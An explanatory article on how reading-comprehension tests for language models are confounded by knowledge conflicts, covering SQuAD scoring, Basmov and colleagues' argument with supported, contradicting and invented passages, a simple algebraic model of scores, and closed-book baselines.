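# Knowledge conflicts and the testing of reading comprehension in language models

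## How reading tests work and where a model's answers come from

A reading comprehension test checks whether a reader has understood a text by asking questions about it. Computer scientists borrowed the idea from schools, and an early collection for machines, from 1999, consisted of 600 real questions for third to sixth graders. Today researchers usually give these tests to large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from an enormous quantity of text and can then answer questions in ordinary English. Researchers have long treated a good score as evidence that a machine understands language. That evidence is weaker for a language model, because it has already learned a great deal from its training text before it takes the test.

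### The passage, the question and the reply

Many later tests copy the format of *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph, and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a "span", a run of words copied from the passage. For example, one paragraph states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". Because the answer is in the text, a simple program can mark responses.

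Every question in that first version had an answer, so a system could pick the likeliest-looking phrase without checking that the passage supported it. To fix this, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote each one so that the paragraph also contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph on conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, so the 1940 act is the tempting wrong answer. The correct response is to abstain, which means replying that the passage does not give the answer. About half of the wrong answers that systems and human readers gave to such questions matched the tempting phrase exactly.

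To test a language model, researchers give it a prompt containing the passage, the question and an instruction. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) instructed GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral to give the shortest possible answer from the text, or the single word "None" if the text held no answer. They included no worked examples, reasoning that ordinary users do not supply any. Their passages are often a single sentence, so length or difficult reasoning is unlikely to explain a failure.

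### Exact match and F1

Two measures do most of the marking. Exact match gives a reply 1 if it is the same as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

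Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, the reply gets its best score against any of them. The score for the whole test is the average over all questions.

One passage that Basmov and colleagues wrote is "The Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now." The question is what the currency of Germany is now, and the reference answer is "Deutsche Mark". Suppose a model replies with the whole passage. Without articles, the reply has seven words, two of which are in the reference answer, so precision is 2/7. Both words of the reference answer are in the reply, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 2/7 × 1 ÷ (2/7 + 1) = 4/9, or about 0.44. The reply's exact-match score is 0.

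Human readers lose marks in the same way. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people scored 77.0 per cent by exact match and 86.8 per cent by F1 on the 2016 test. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

For questions that the passage does not answer, an abstention scores 1 on either measure and any other response scores 0. On the 2018 test, where about half the questions had no answer, a program that always abstained would have reached an F1 of 48.9.

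### Two places an answer can come from

The Deutsche Mark passage is deliberately false. Germans have paid in euros since 2002, and any broadly trained model has been trained on that fact many times. The model can therefore answer from the passage or from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Augenstein (2026) calls this stored knowledge "parametric knowledge" in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. "Memory" is a shorter name for it. A tester can check a model's memory by asking the question closed-book, meaning without the passage, so that the model can only answer from memory or by guessing.

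Here the passage and the model's memory disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of knowledge conflict from two others, conflicts between supplied texts and conflicts within the model's memory. The last kind appears when a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question. The conflict between passage and memory matters most for a reading test with a single passage.

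For the currency question, the text answer is the one the passage gives, "Deutsche Mark". The memory answer is the one the model learned in training, "The Euro", which Basmov and colleagues did get as a reply. An abstention is the reply "None". For comparison, the table adds the over-long text answer from the calculation above and a plain mistake.

| Reply | What it is | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
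| Deutsche Mark | text answer | 1 | 1 |
| The Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now | text answer, too long | 0 | 0.44 |
| The Euro | memory answer | 0 | 0 |
| None | abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | wrong phrase from the passage | 0 | 0 |

The bottom three rows earn the same mark, but only "Germany" clearly shows bad reading. A model could give either of the other two answers after reading the sentence correctly. If the passage had named the euro instead, "The Euro" would have earned full marks, and the mark would not show whether the model took the answer from the passage or from its training.

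The 2016 test was less exposed to this problem than the later tests based on it. Its rules required a system to choose a span of the passage as its answer, and a system built that way cannot answer "The Euro" from a sentence that never mentions the euro. A language model writes its answer freely, so it can ignore an instruction to copy from the passage, and the marking script has no category for answers that ignore the instruction.

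### Understanding the text and keeping to it

Basmov and colleagues distinguish between understanding a supplied text and being context-faithful, which means answering only from that text regardless of what the model has memorized. A model must do both, but a reading test combines the two in one score.

Whether a model answers from a passage is a separate question from whether it understands the passage. A model that replies "The Euro" has not answered from the passage, but it may have understood it. A model that gives "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the name of the 1937 whale treaty has taken its answer from the passage, as instructed, but has misread it.

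The line between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because reading requires knowledge. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 questions from their 2016 dataset by the reasoning each one needed, and 9.1 per cent required knowledge of the world to connect the question with the passage. One asks which governing bodies have veto power, while the passage mentions the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, so a reader has to know that these are governing bodies. Taken literally, a ban on using anything from training would exclude that knowledge, along with the meanings of the words. The workable version lets a model use what it learned in training to interpret the passage but not to supply the answer.

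*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google test suite, gives evidence that recalling facts and keeping to a text are separate abilities. One part asks models factual questions that they must answer from memory. Another gives them a document, tells them to use nothing else, and checks whether the document supports their long replies. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 on memory and 36.2 on the documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7 on memory and 69.9 on the documents.

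The size of the gap within one model means little, because the team kept only memory questions that five other models had all got wrong. The reversal between the models is harder to explain this way. Even so, the document score does not isolate context-faithfulness, because an unsupported sentence lowers the score by the same amount whether it comes from memory or from misreading the document.

### Where the difference matters

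Many AI products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant pages, the system puts them in the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. This makes sense only if the pages are more current or more authoritative than the model's memory, and it fails if the model reads them and answers from memory anyway.

Stale answers are common. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters put news questions to four assistants. Three of them, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, named Francis as pope after his death, according to RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025). The German broadcaster's own account, DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, adds that Olaf Scholz was named as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. These cases do not show whether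 the assistants had fetched a page with the right name on it. If they had not, the search was at fault and the model's reading was not tested.

In November 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and showed it news articles to prove that the year was 2025. Storyboard18 reported that the model insisted it was 2024, the last year in its training data, and called the articles fabricated. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the search tool, so the model had only his articles to go on. It presumably understood the date in them, since it dismissed them as forgeries because of that date. The failure seems to be one of trust in the text, which more practice at reading might not fix.

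Checking claims against a source raises the same difficulty. A claim checker must decide whether the evidence it is given supports a claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked a model to give a verdict and cite sentences as evidence, deleted those sentences, and asked again. A model that relied on the evidence should now answer that it has too little information.

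With all the evidence in place, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave the right verdict on 83 per cent of claims drawn from Wikipedia. After the sentences it cited were deleted, it still gave that verdict on about 47 per cent. This is partly because another sentence in the same document may support the claim just as well. But after four rounds of deletion the figure was still about 27 per cent, and about 19 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. On scientific claims, GPT-4o-mini abandoned almost all of its verdicts by the fourth round. This difference would be expected if the model had memorised the Wikipedia facts but not the scientific ones, though the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

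Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, repeatedly asked seven models for verdicts on claims without giving them evidence, then selected the claims on which a model gave the same wrong verdict every time. When they supplied accurate, relevant evidence for these claims, it corrected the verdict in only 25 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The instructions also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, so the remaining errors were not simply failures to follow instructions.

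It is not always desirable for a model to follow the passage. In the same experiment, Sun and colleagues also gave the models doctored evidence on claims they had previously judged correctly, and counted it a success when a model kept its verdict. DeepSeek-v3 did so 72 per cent of the time when its first verdict had been consistent, and Llama 3 8B did so 30 per cent of the time. Somebody who pastes a dubious web page about the Deutsche Mark into a chatbot and wants to know what money to take to Berlin is better served by the answer "The Euro". That answer is wrong only in a reading test, where answers are judged against the passage even when it is false.

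### Memory as a confound

Memory is therefore a confound in reading tests, because it affects a model's score and can be mistaken for the reading ability the test is meant to measure. An eye test can go wrong in a similar way. A patient with poor eyesight who memorized the letter chart in the waiting room can recite the bottom line, and the optician will overrate his sight. A small child with perfect eyesight who does not yet know her letters will do badly, and the optician may underrate hers. The chart is not faulty in either case, and counting the correct letters more carefully would not help. The optician needs a chart the patient has not seen, or one with pictures for the child.

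## Why a wrong answer need not mean the passage was misread

Most researchers who study knowledge conflicts ask whether a model follows the passage or its own memory. They show the model a passage that contradicts its memory, ask a question about it, and count how many answers come from each source. The results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known ones. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in the passage, and their models answered from memory 47 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written false passages, their models followed the passage 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the false passages. Other researchers, whose work *Memory vs. Context?* summarises, search the network for components that favour one source or the other.

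Basmov and colleagues claim that knowledge conflicts harm our ability to measure understanding, which is different from harming understanding itself. They quote an example from Zhou and colleagues (2023) in which the passage names Elon Musk as the owner and chief executive of Twitter, the question asks who the chief executive is, and the model replies "Jack Dorsey". The model seems to have misread the passage, but it could have understood the two short sentences and answered from memory anyway, and the answer would be marked 0 in both cases.

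A low score on passages that contradict a model's prior knowledge accurately measures poor reading if the conflict harms the model's understanding. But if the conflict harms the measurement instead, the model may read well despite the low score, so a tester has to know which is happening.

### The argument step by step

Basmov and colleagues' argument has six steps:

1. A reading test takes right answers as evidence that a model has understood the passage, and wrong answers as evidence that it has not.
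2. A language model can also answer from memory.
3. When the passage and memory agree, the model can give the right answer without understanding the passage.
4. When they clash, the model can understand the passage and still give the memory answer or abstain. Both replies count as wrong.
5. So a right answer on a supported passage is weak evidence of understanding, and a wrong answer on a contradicting passage is weak evidence of misreading.
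6. Anyone who wants to measure understanding therefore needs passages that memory neither supports nor contradicts. Basmov and colleagues write them about invented people and things.

Earlier researchers proposed testing models with passages that contradict what they have memorized, so that models would not get credit for reciting. This partly works. A model cannot recall a false answer it never learned, so one that replies "Deutsche Mark" has almost certainly used the passage. But a model that gives a different answer may have understood the passage and still be marked as having misread it.

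Steps 3 and 4 show that a wrong answer need not mean poor understanding, but not that any particular model read well. Basmov and colleagues sorted their models' errors by hand. On contradicting passages that plainly stated the answer, 93 per cent of the errors were abstentions and 7 per cent were memory answers such as "The Euro". The abstentions are hard to interpret, because a model that looked for the answer and failed to find it should also reply "None". The clash is probably to blame, though, because the same models answered almost every question correctly when invented names replaced the real ones.

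### A simple model of the scores

Some arithmetic shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a tester writes one test in three versions, with supported, contradicting and invented passages, and every passage states the answer. Three quantities then fix a model's scores:

- r is the share of questions for which the model reads the passage correctly.
- m is the share of misread questions that the model still gets right from memory, when the passage agrees with memory.
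- s is the share of correctly read questions that the model loses through a shift to memory, when the passage clashes with it.

On supported passages, the model answers a fraction r of the questions correctly by reading, and memory supplies the right answer to a fraction m of those it misread. On contradicting passages, memory cannot help, and the model answers wrongly on a fraction s of the questions it read correctly. On invented passages, its accuracy depends only on its reading.

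Supported score = r + (1 − r)m

Contradicting score = r(1 − s)

Invented score = r

Suppose two models both have m = 0.8. Model A reads 90% of passages correctly, but when a correctly read passage conflicts with its memory, it gives the passage's answer only 70% of the time. Model B reads only 65% of passages correctly, but gives the passage's answer 97% of the time in such conflicts. Model A's supported score is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.98, and its contradicting score is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Model B's scores are 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.93 and 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.63.

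| Model | r | s | Supported | Contradicting | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The two models tie on contradicting passages, although Model B misreads 35 passages in every hundred and Model A misreads ten. Both score very high on supported passages. The supported score is m + r(1 − m), where m is the share of answers the model remembers and r is the share of passages it reads correctly. A difference in reading is therefore multiplied by 1 − m, here one fifth, so a gap of 25 points shrinks to 5. If a model remembers nearly everything the passages cover, m is close to 1 and the supported test hardly measures reading.

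Giving a model both the supported and the contradicting version helps, though only so far. The supported score can never fall below r and the contradicting score can never rise above it, so r must lie between them. For Model A that leaves anything from 0.63 to 0.98, and every value in the range fits some choice of m and s. The invented version supplies the missing number. Once the tester knows r, the rest follows:

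m = (supported score − r) ÷ (1 − r)

s = 1 − (contradicting score ÷ r)

If the supported and contradicting scores are close together, the range is narrow and the tester can skip the invented version. Basmov and colleagues found that on plainly stated passages, LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 did about equally well whether or not the passage agreed with memory, although GPT-4 did so with only one of the two prompts they tried. With the other prompt, its F1 on contradicting passages fell below 70 per cent. Since s depends on both the model and the prompt, a tester cannot assume that its value in one experiment will hold in the next.

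### What the formulas assume

The formulas treat r as the same in all three versions. Basmov and colleagues kept their versions similar to make this plausible. In the supported passage, Mary Wollstonecraft fights for women's rights. In the contradicting one, she fights for immigrants' rights, and in the invented one, "the Zogloxians" fight for women's rights. Even these small changes could affect r. An odd name may be harder to process, or it may make the relevant part of the passage easier to find because the question repeats it.

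A more serious possibility is that the conflict itself makes the model misread. Then r is lower on contradicting passages than on invented ones, and the more common claim, that conflicts harm understanding, is true. The model would score 0.63 on contradicting passages whether its r there was 0.63 with no shift to memory or 0.90 with a shift of 0.30.

The formulas also assume that a model that misreads the passage never gives the text answer by luck. That is doubtful when the whole passage is "Zorg is a stew" and the question is what Zorg is, since there is only one sensible phrase to copy. Suppose each model gives the text answer by luck on one misread question in five. On invented passages Model A then scores 0.92 and Model B 0.72, so the measured gap in reading shrinks from 25 points to 20. On contradicting passages Model A scores 0.65 and Model B 0.70, so the worse reader is now ahead.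 Luck always helps the worse reader more because it misreads more questions.

The formulas hold only for questions that the passage answers. When the correct response is to abstain, a knowledge conflict can raise the score because it makes models abstain more often. Basmov and colleagues say such answers are often "right for the wrong reasons".

### Readers need prior knowledge

A reading teacher might object that nobody reads without prior knowledge, so a test that strips it out no longer measures reading. The classic evidence is a baseball study at an American middle school, *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (Recht and Leslie, 1988). Recht and Leslie quizzed all 624 pupils on baseball and chose 64, in four groups of 16: good readers who knew a lot about baseball, good readers who knew little, and poor readers of both kinds. Each pupil silently read a 625-word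 account of half an inning, in five parts. After each part, the pupil re-enacted the play by moving wooden players around a model field, then described it aloud.

Of 40 possible correct moves, good readers who knew baseball made 31.4 on average and poor readers who knew it made 27.5. Good readers who knew little about baseball made 18.8, and poor readers who knew little about it made 13.9. The groups' retellings ranked in the same order. Knowing baseball mattered far more than reading ability, which had no statistically significant effect. According to Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading*, thirty years of later studies confirmed the finding.

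Reading skill may still have made a difference. The better readers scored higher at both levels of knowledge, and groups of 16 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Recht and Leslie also left out pupils with very weak vocabularies, and the examiner helped with unfamiliar words. But the effect of knowledge was large however the results are interpreted.

The study is based on schema theory. A schema is a structure of existing knowledge, for example about how a baseball game goes, into which a reader fits the details of a new text. According to *Schema Theory and Reading Comprehension*, the words on the page do not fully determine the meaning, and readers construct the rest from what they already know and from the situation. If that is right, a model that uses what it already knows to interpret a passage is doing what good readers do.

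Knowing baseball could not give the pupils the answers, so the baseball study supports the objection less well than it first appears to. Recht and Leslie had adapted the account from an older text, changing the names to make it a game between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers. A pupil who knew the rules could follow it more easily, but had to read it to find out who scored. In that respect it resembles an invented passage that tells made-up events in familiar terms. "The Euro" is a different use of knowledge, because there memory supplies the answer itself.

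Children's beliefs can affect what they take from a text that contradicts them. *Some context on context* (2020) points out that the usual interpretation of the baseball study encourages the idea that knowledgeable readers need not pay close attention to the text. *Prior Knowledge Activation and the Comprehension of Compatible and Incompatible Text* (Alvermann, Smith and Readence, 1985) tested what happens when the text conflicts with what readers believe. Fifty-two sixth-graders read a passage on rattlesnakes, which fitted what children already thought, and one on sunlight, which contained counter-intuitive facts. Some of the children first recalled what they believed about each subject. These children let their earlier beliefs override the sunlight passage, but recalling prior knowledge made no difference on the rattlesnake passage.

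*Learning New Information from Text* comes even closer to the three kinds of passage. It sorted children's prior knowledge as correct, wrong or missing, and then tested what they recognized from expository texts. The children were better at learning wholly new information than at correcting wrong beliefs. When the text contradicted a belief, they answered from the belief. They relied on the text only when they had no relevant knowledge, or thought they had none, and they did better in those cases. So people, too, can answer wrongly when a text contradicts what they believe, and can read more attentively when the subject is new to them.

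Educators have treated the influence of prior knowledge as a flaw in reading tests. Johnston (1981), in *Prior Knowledge and Reading Comprehension Test Bias*, measured prior knowledge with questions that pupils could answer without the passage, much like a closed-book test. He also made a familiar text unfamiliar by replacing some of its words with made-up ones, more than forty years before the Zogloxians. One conventional remedy, combining results from several topics, removed the bias from prior knowledge in his data but increased the bias from intelligence. He preferred to correct each pupil's score using a vocabulary test on the topic. Combining topics is unlikely to work for a language model, which has learned something about almost all of them.

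Part of the objection still holds. *The Effect of Background Knowledge on Young Children's Comprehension* (Pearson, Hansen and Gordon, 1979) distinguishes questions that a text answers outright from questions that also need outside knowledge. In its example, a king prohibits public meetings because he is afraid of an uprising. The text answers "Who prohibited public meetings?", but only someone who knows something about kings can answer "Why was the King afraid of an uprising?"

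They then gave a story about spiders to twenty second-graders, ten who knew a lot about the subject and ten who knew little. The knowledgeable children did significantly better on the questions that needed outside knowledge. On the other questions, their lead was smaller and not significant. The difference between these two leads was not significant either, so the evidence that knowledge matters more for one type of question is only suggestive. Still, Basmov and colleagues' argument is safest for questions that the passage answers outright. For a question like the one about the king's fear, a tester cannot remove the reader's knowledge without making the question unanswerable.

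The results are also relevant to r. If knowledge of a subject helps readers follow a text about it, a model may read familiar subjects better than invented ones. Its score on invented passages would then understate how well it reads about a real subject such as Germany.

### The instruction was to use the text

Another critic might say that the mark of 0 is fair, because keeping to the text was part of the task and the model didn't do that when it answered "The Euro".

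The score of 0.63 is adequate for many purposes, such as choosing a model to answer questions from retrieved documents. The user then cares how often the answers match the documents, and Models A and B are equally bad at this when the documents clash with memory. But reporting 0.63 as a measure of reading is a mistake, because it leads developers to the wrong repair. If they eliminated only the shift to memory, Model A would rise to 0.90 and Model B only to 0.65. If they perfected only the reading, Model A would rise to 0.70 and Model B to 0.97.

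Which behaviour counts as correct also depends on the task. *Three Regimes* cites a 2025 experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 was 89.2 per cent accurate on tasks that called for its own knowledge. When the prompt contained a plausible passage that conflicted with that knowledge, accuracy fell to 33.7 per cent. *Three Regimes* attributes the drop to a mismatch between the task and the passage. The drop is not a sign that GPT-5.2 had become worse at reading, since it had to read the passage to follow it, and the same behaviour would have earned high marks on a reading test with the same passages.

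Basmov and colleagues added an instruction telling the models to disregard their world knowledge and use only the text. Scores rose for most models, and the differences between supported, contradicting and invented passages became somewhat smaller, especially for GPT-4, but they did not disappear. So the problem was not simply that the models hadn't realized they should ignore what they knew. A critic can fairly call this disobedience, but a model can disobey an instruction to use only the text without misreading the passage.

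The reply format may also have contributed to the wrong answers. If a model understood the sentence about the Deutsche Mark but judged it false, the format did not let it answer that the sentence was false, and "None" may have been the closest available answer.

### Whether anyone could tell from outside

The last objection is that "it understood but answered otherwise" could excuse any failure, just as a student who fails an exam can always claim to have known the material. If the model would give the same answer whether or not it understood the passage, the claim seems impossible to check.

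The objection applies equally to a tester who says that the model misread the passage, because the tester has only the same reply as evidence. Basmov and colleagues argue that this reply cannot show whether the model understood. The objection therefore challenges only the further claim that a given model did understand, not their point about measurement.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and concludes that passing a single test does not establish an ability and failing it does not disprove one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply it almost entirely in one direction, to explain away successes. They call the assumption that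 a failure always means the ability is missing "auxiliary oversight." Basmov and colleagues' argument applies the distinction in both directions, to successes on supported passages and to failures on contradicting ones.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe a case in which memory was shown to interfere with an ability. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that ten plus four makes two. The network developed a general method, but it had also memorized individual sums, and these kept its test results down until a later stage of training removed them. This shows that stored answers can mask a working ability in a neural network. But a small network doing arithmetic is very different from GPT-4 answering "None", so the case makes the shift to memory credible without showing that it happened.

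This excuse also needs a limit. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure counts against an ability unless some equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. Their example is a language model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. This explanation is good because we have independent reasons to believe it.

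If errors on passages that contradict a model's knowledge are ordinary misreadings unrelated to the conflict, models should make about as many errors when invented names replace the real ones, and some errors should be wrong phrases copied from the passage. If the conflict causes the errors, they should mostly disappear when the names are invented, and the errors on the conflicting passages should be abstentions and answers from memory. Basmov and colleagues' results fit the second pattern. The types of error are weaker evidence than the change in their number, because a one-sentence passage offers few wrong phrases to copy. Both are patterns over many questions, so they do not show why a model answered "None" to a particular question.

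The same results would appear if the clash made the model misread, so r may drop on contradicting passages. Basmov and colleagues' working hypothesis, which they say needs more evidence, is that a model first decides whether the text answers the question, then compares the text's answer with its memory, and usually abstains if the two differ. If this is right, the model works out the text's answer before it abstains, and researchers should be able to find that answer in the network's internal activity.

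## Finding out what the model already believes

A passage contradicts a model's memory only if the model remembers something different. To use Basmov and colleagues' three kinds of passage, a tester therefore has to find out what the model remembers, and the obvious way is to ask the questions without the passage. Psychologists tested students this way long before anyone tried it on language models, and they disagreed about what the results meant.

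### Students without the passages

The reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, has multiple-choice questions about passages. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments in which 197 college students answered these questions without the passages and did far better than chance. According to the Roanoke Times' *Reading Part/ Guessers May Do OK on SAT Test* (1991), Katz's students got 38 per cent right on the existing test and 43 per cent on a revised version due in 1994. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would have earned about 20 per cent. A student who knew 22.5 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 38 per cent on average.

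The students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal scores on the real SAT. The questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard for ordinary test-takers too. Katz and colleagues concluded that SAT reading scores depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages. Lawrence Hecht of the College Board, which runs the exam, replied that reading comprehension also covers the wording of the questions and answers. He has a point, since working out an answer from the wording does involve reading, but it doesn't involve understanding the passage.

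Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, argued on statistical grounds that Katz's team had exaggerated the part played by everything outside the passage. They used regression to see which of 65 features, 46 of the passage and 19 of the question, predicted the difficulty of reading questions from several entrance exams. The passage features sometimes accounted for more than half of the variation in difficulty, and the question features for little. In their 1995 reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz's team treated the high correlation between performance with and without the passages as their more important finding.

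Both results can be true. A dense passage on an obscure subject probably comes with hard questions about that subject, so its features could predict difficulty even for students who never see it. The regression explains why some questions are harder than others, but it does not measure how many marks students would keep without the passage.

The year before Freedle and Kostin published their objection, ETS, which develops the SAT, studied the revised exam. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave the questions without passages to verbally able students at eight secondary schools and asked how they had chosen their answers. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that the 350 students beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. That is a modest gain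 from reading the passage, although comparing able students with a general group probably understates it.

The students most often said they had picked answers consistent with the other questions or pieced together the passage's theme from the whole set of questions, and these strategies also worked best. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that students guessed better as they saw more questions about the same missing passage. Freedle and Kostin argued that looking for a coherent theme is also part of normal reading, and judged the test probably valid.

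Clues from neighbouring questions cannot fully explain this. FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002), compiled by a group critical of standardized tests, summarises a 1991 experiment in which Katz's team shuffled the questions. Students without passages still beat chance, and did not do significantly worse than students who saw the questions in order. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* describes a later test of two forms of the revised exam, in which students without passages again did much better than chance and the researchers classed more than 60 per cent of the questions as flawed.

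The students had used general knowledge, the answer options and the other questions. A language model can use all three, but a tester can prevent it from using the other questions by putting each question in a separate prompt.

### Machines without the passages

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the equivalent experiment on the reading comprehension models of the time. They scrambled either the passages or the questions in five popular datasets, so that a model could learn only from the part left intact.

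Programs hardly needed the passage on some of the datasets. bAbI is a collection of stories generated from templates. On one of its 20 tasks, a program scored 91 per cent from the question alone and 93 per cent with the story. In the Children's Book Test, a program reads 20 sentences from a book and fills in a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, the program did better without the 20 sentences (55.7 per cent) than with them (52.5 per cent), presumably because it could guess the verb from the rest of the sentence.

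SQuAD was the best test of whether a model uses the passage. A leading model's F1 was 79.1 with the passage and 4.0 without it. A set of CNN news questions was also a good test, with scores of 77.8 per cent with the passage and 25.6 per cent without it. That dataset has codes in place of names, so a model could not use what it had learned about particular people.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone publishing a reading dataset, or a program that does well on one, also publish the scores without the passage and the scores without the question. They worried that researchers had little incentive to do so, because a high score without the passage makes a new dataset look bad. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) found that automated systems still did significantly better than random guessing on multiple-choice tests without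 the passage.

The programs of 2018 had learned mainly from each dataset's own training questions, so their scores without the passage mostly reflect clues in the dataset that give away the answers. A language model has also learned from a large part of the web, including Wikipedia, where SQuAD's paragraphs come from. SQuAD's good result in 2018 therefore does not carry over to language models, and a tester has to repeat the check without the passage for every new model.

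### How to read a closed-book score

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested what four small OLMo models, whose training data is public, already believed. They told each model to answer the question, or to return "unanswerable" if it had no answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, had GPT-4.1 write four-option questions from news articles less than a day old. They put 2,350 of these to a range of models, first without the articles and then with them.

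The table sets some of the scores beside what a model that knew nothing could earn.

| Test | Closed-book score (%) | Score with no knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (2016 version) | 2–6 | about 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018 version) | 52–56 | about 50, by always abstaining |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 36–61 | about 50, by tossing a coin |
| OKBench (four options) | 27–57 | 25, by guessing |

Without the passage, the OLMo models score ten times as high on SQuAD 2.0 as on SQuAD 1.1 because the later version includes unanswerable questions and gives credit for abstaining on them. A model can earn this credit through ignorance. For example, a model that doesn't know the name of the 1937 whale treaty is marked right for replying "unanswerable", but it would be marked wrong for giving the treaty's real name, because the paragraph never mentions it.

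Wu and colleagues do not give separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, but we can estimate how much of the total could come from abstaining. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable and a model abstains on all of them, then gets 5.8 per cent on the other half, as the best model did on SQuAD 1.1. Its total would be 50 + 2.9, or about 53 per cent. The actual scores are close to this, though three of the four models did slightly better. Either they could answer more questions than their SQuAD 1.1 scores suggest, or more than half the questions in the sample were unanswerable. The second is plausible, because the team kept an answerable question only if its answer was still present in a later edit of the Wikipedia paragraph. Either way, abstentions account for most of the score.

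Every BoolQ question has a true-or-false answer, so "unanswerable" is always marked wrong. A model that abstains on 27 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest at random scores about 36 per cent, which is what the weakest model got. Three of the four models scored below 50. The best scored 61, but a model that always replied "true" would match that if 61 per cent of the answers were "true". Guessing could therefore explain all four scores, but the scores don't prove that the models knew nothing. A tester would need the share of "true" answers and the number of abstentions to find out.

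A low score can also mislead. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) asked three other models SQuAD's questions closed-book and kept the 57 to 67 per cent where the model's answer clashed with the passage. It found no clash in the remaining 33 to 43 per cent, far more than the 2 to 6 per cent that the OLMo models got right. The models, samples and marking differed, but the OLMo models may also have withheld answers they could have given because they were allowed to answer "unanswerable".

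Using recent news does not stop models from answering from memory either. On OKBench, the smallest Llama model scored 26.6 per cent without the article, close to chance, and the largest scored 57.2 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this to questions about stories that had been running for months, since larger models know more of the background. A few questions were not about news. Human reviewers objected to one that asked when the boxer George Foreman was born.

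The closed-book score helps to estimate r, the share of passages that a model reads correctly. Most of the models above a few billion parameters scored about 95 per cent once they had the article. If a closed-book score c stands in for m, the share of misread questions that memory rescues, then the formula for supported passages gives:

r = (score with passage − c) ÷ (1 − c)

With 0.95 and 0.57, r is 0.38 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.88. This assumes that a model's memory is as accurate on the questions it misreads as on the others. If models tend to misread obscure questions, memory supplies the right answer to fewer of them, and r is higher than 0.88.

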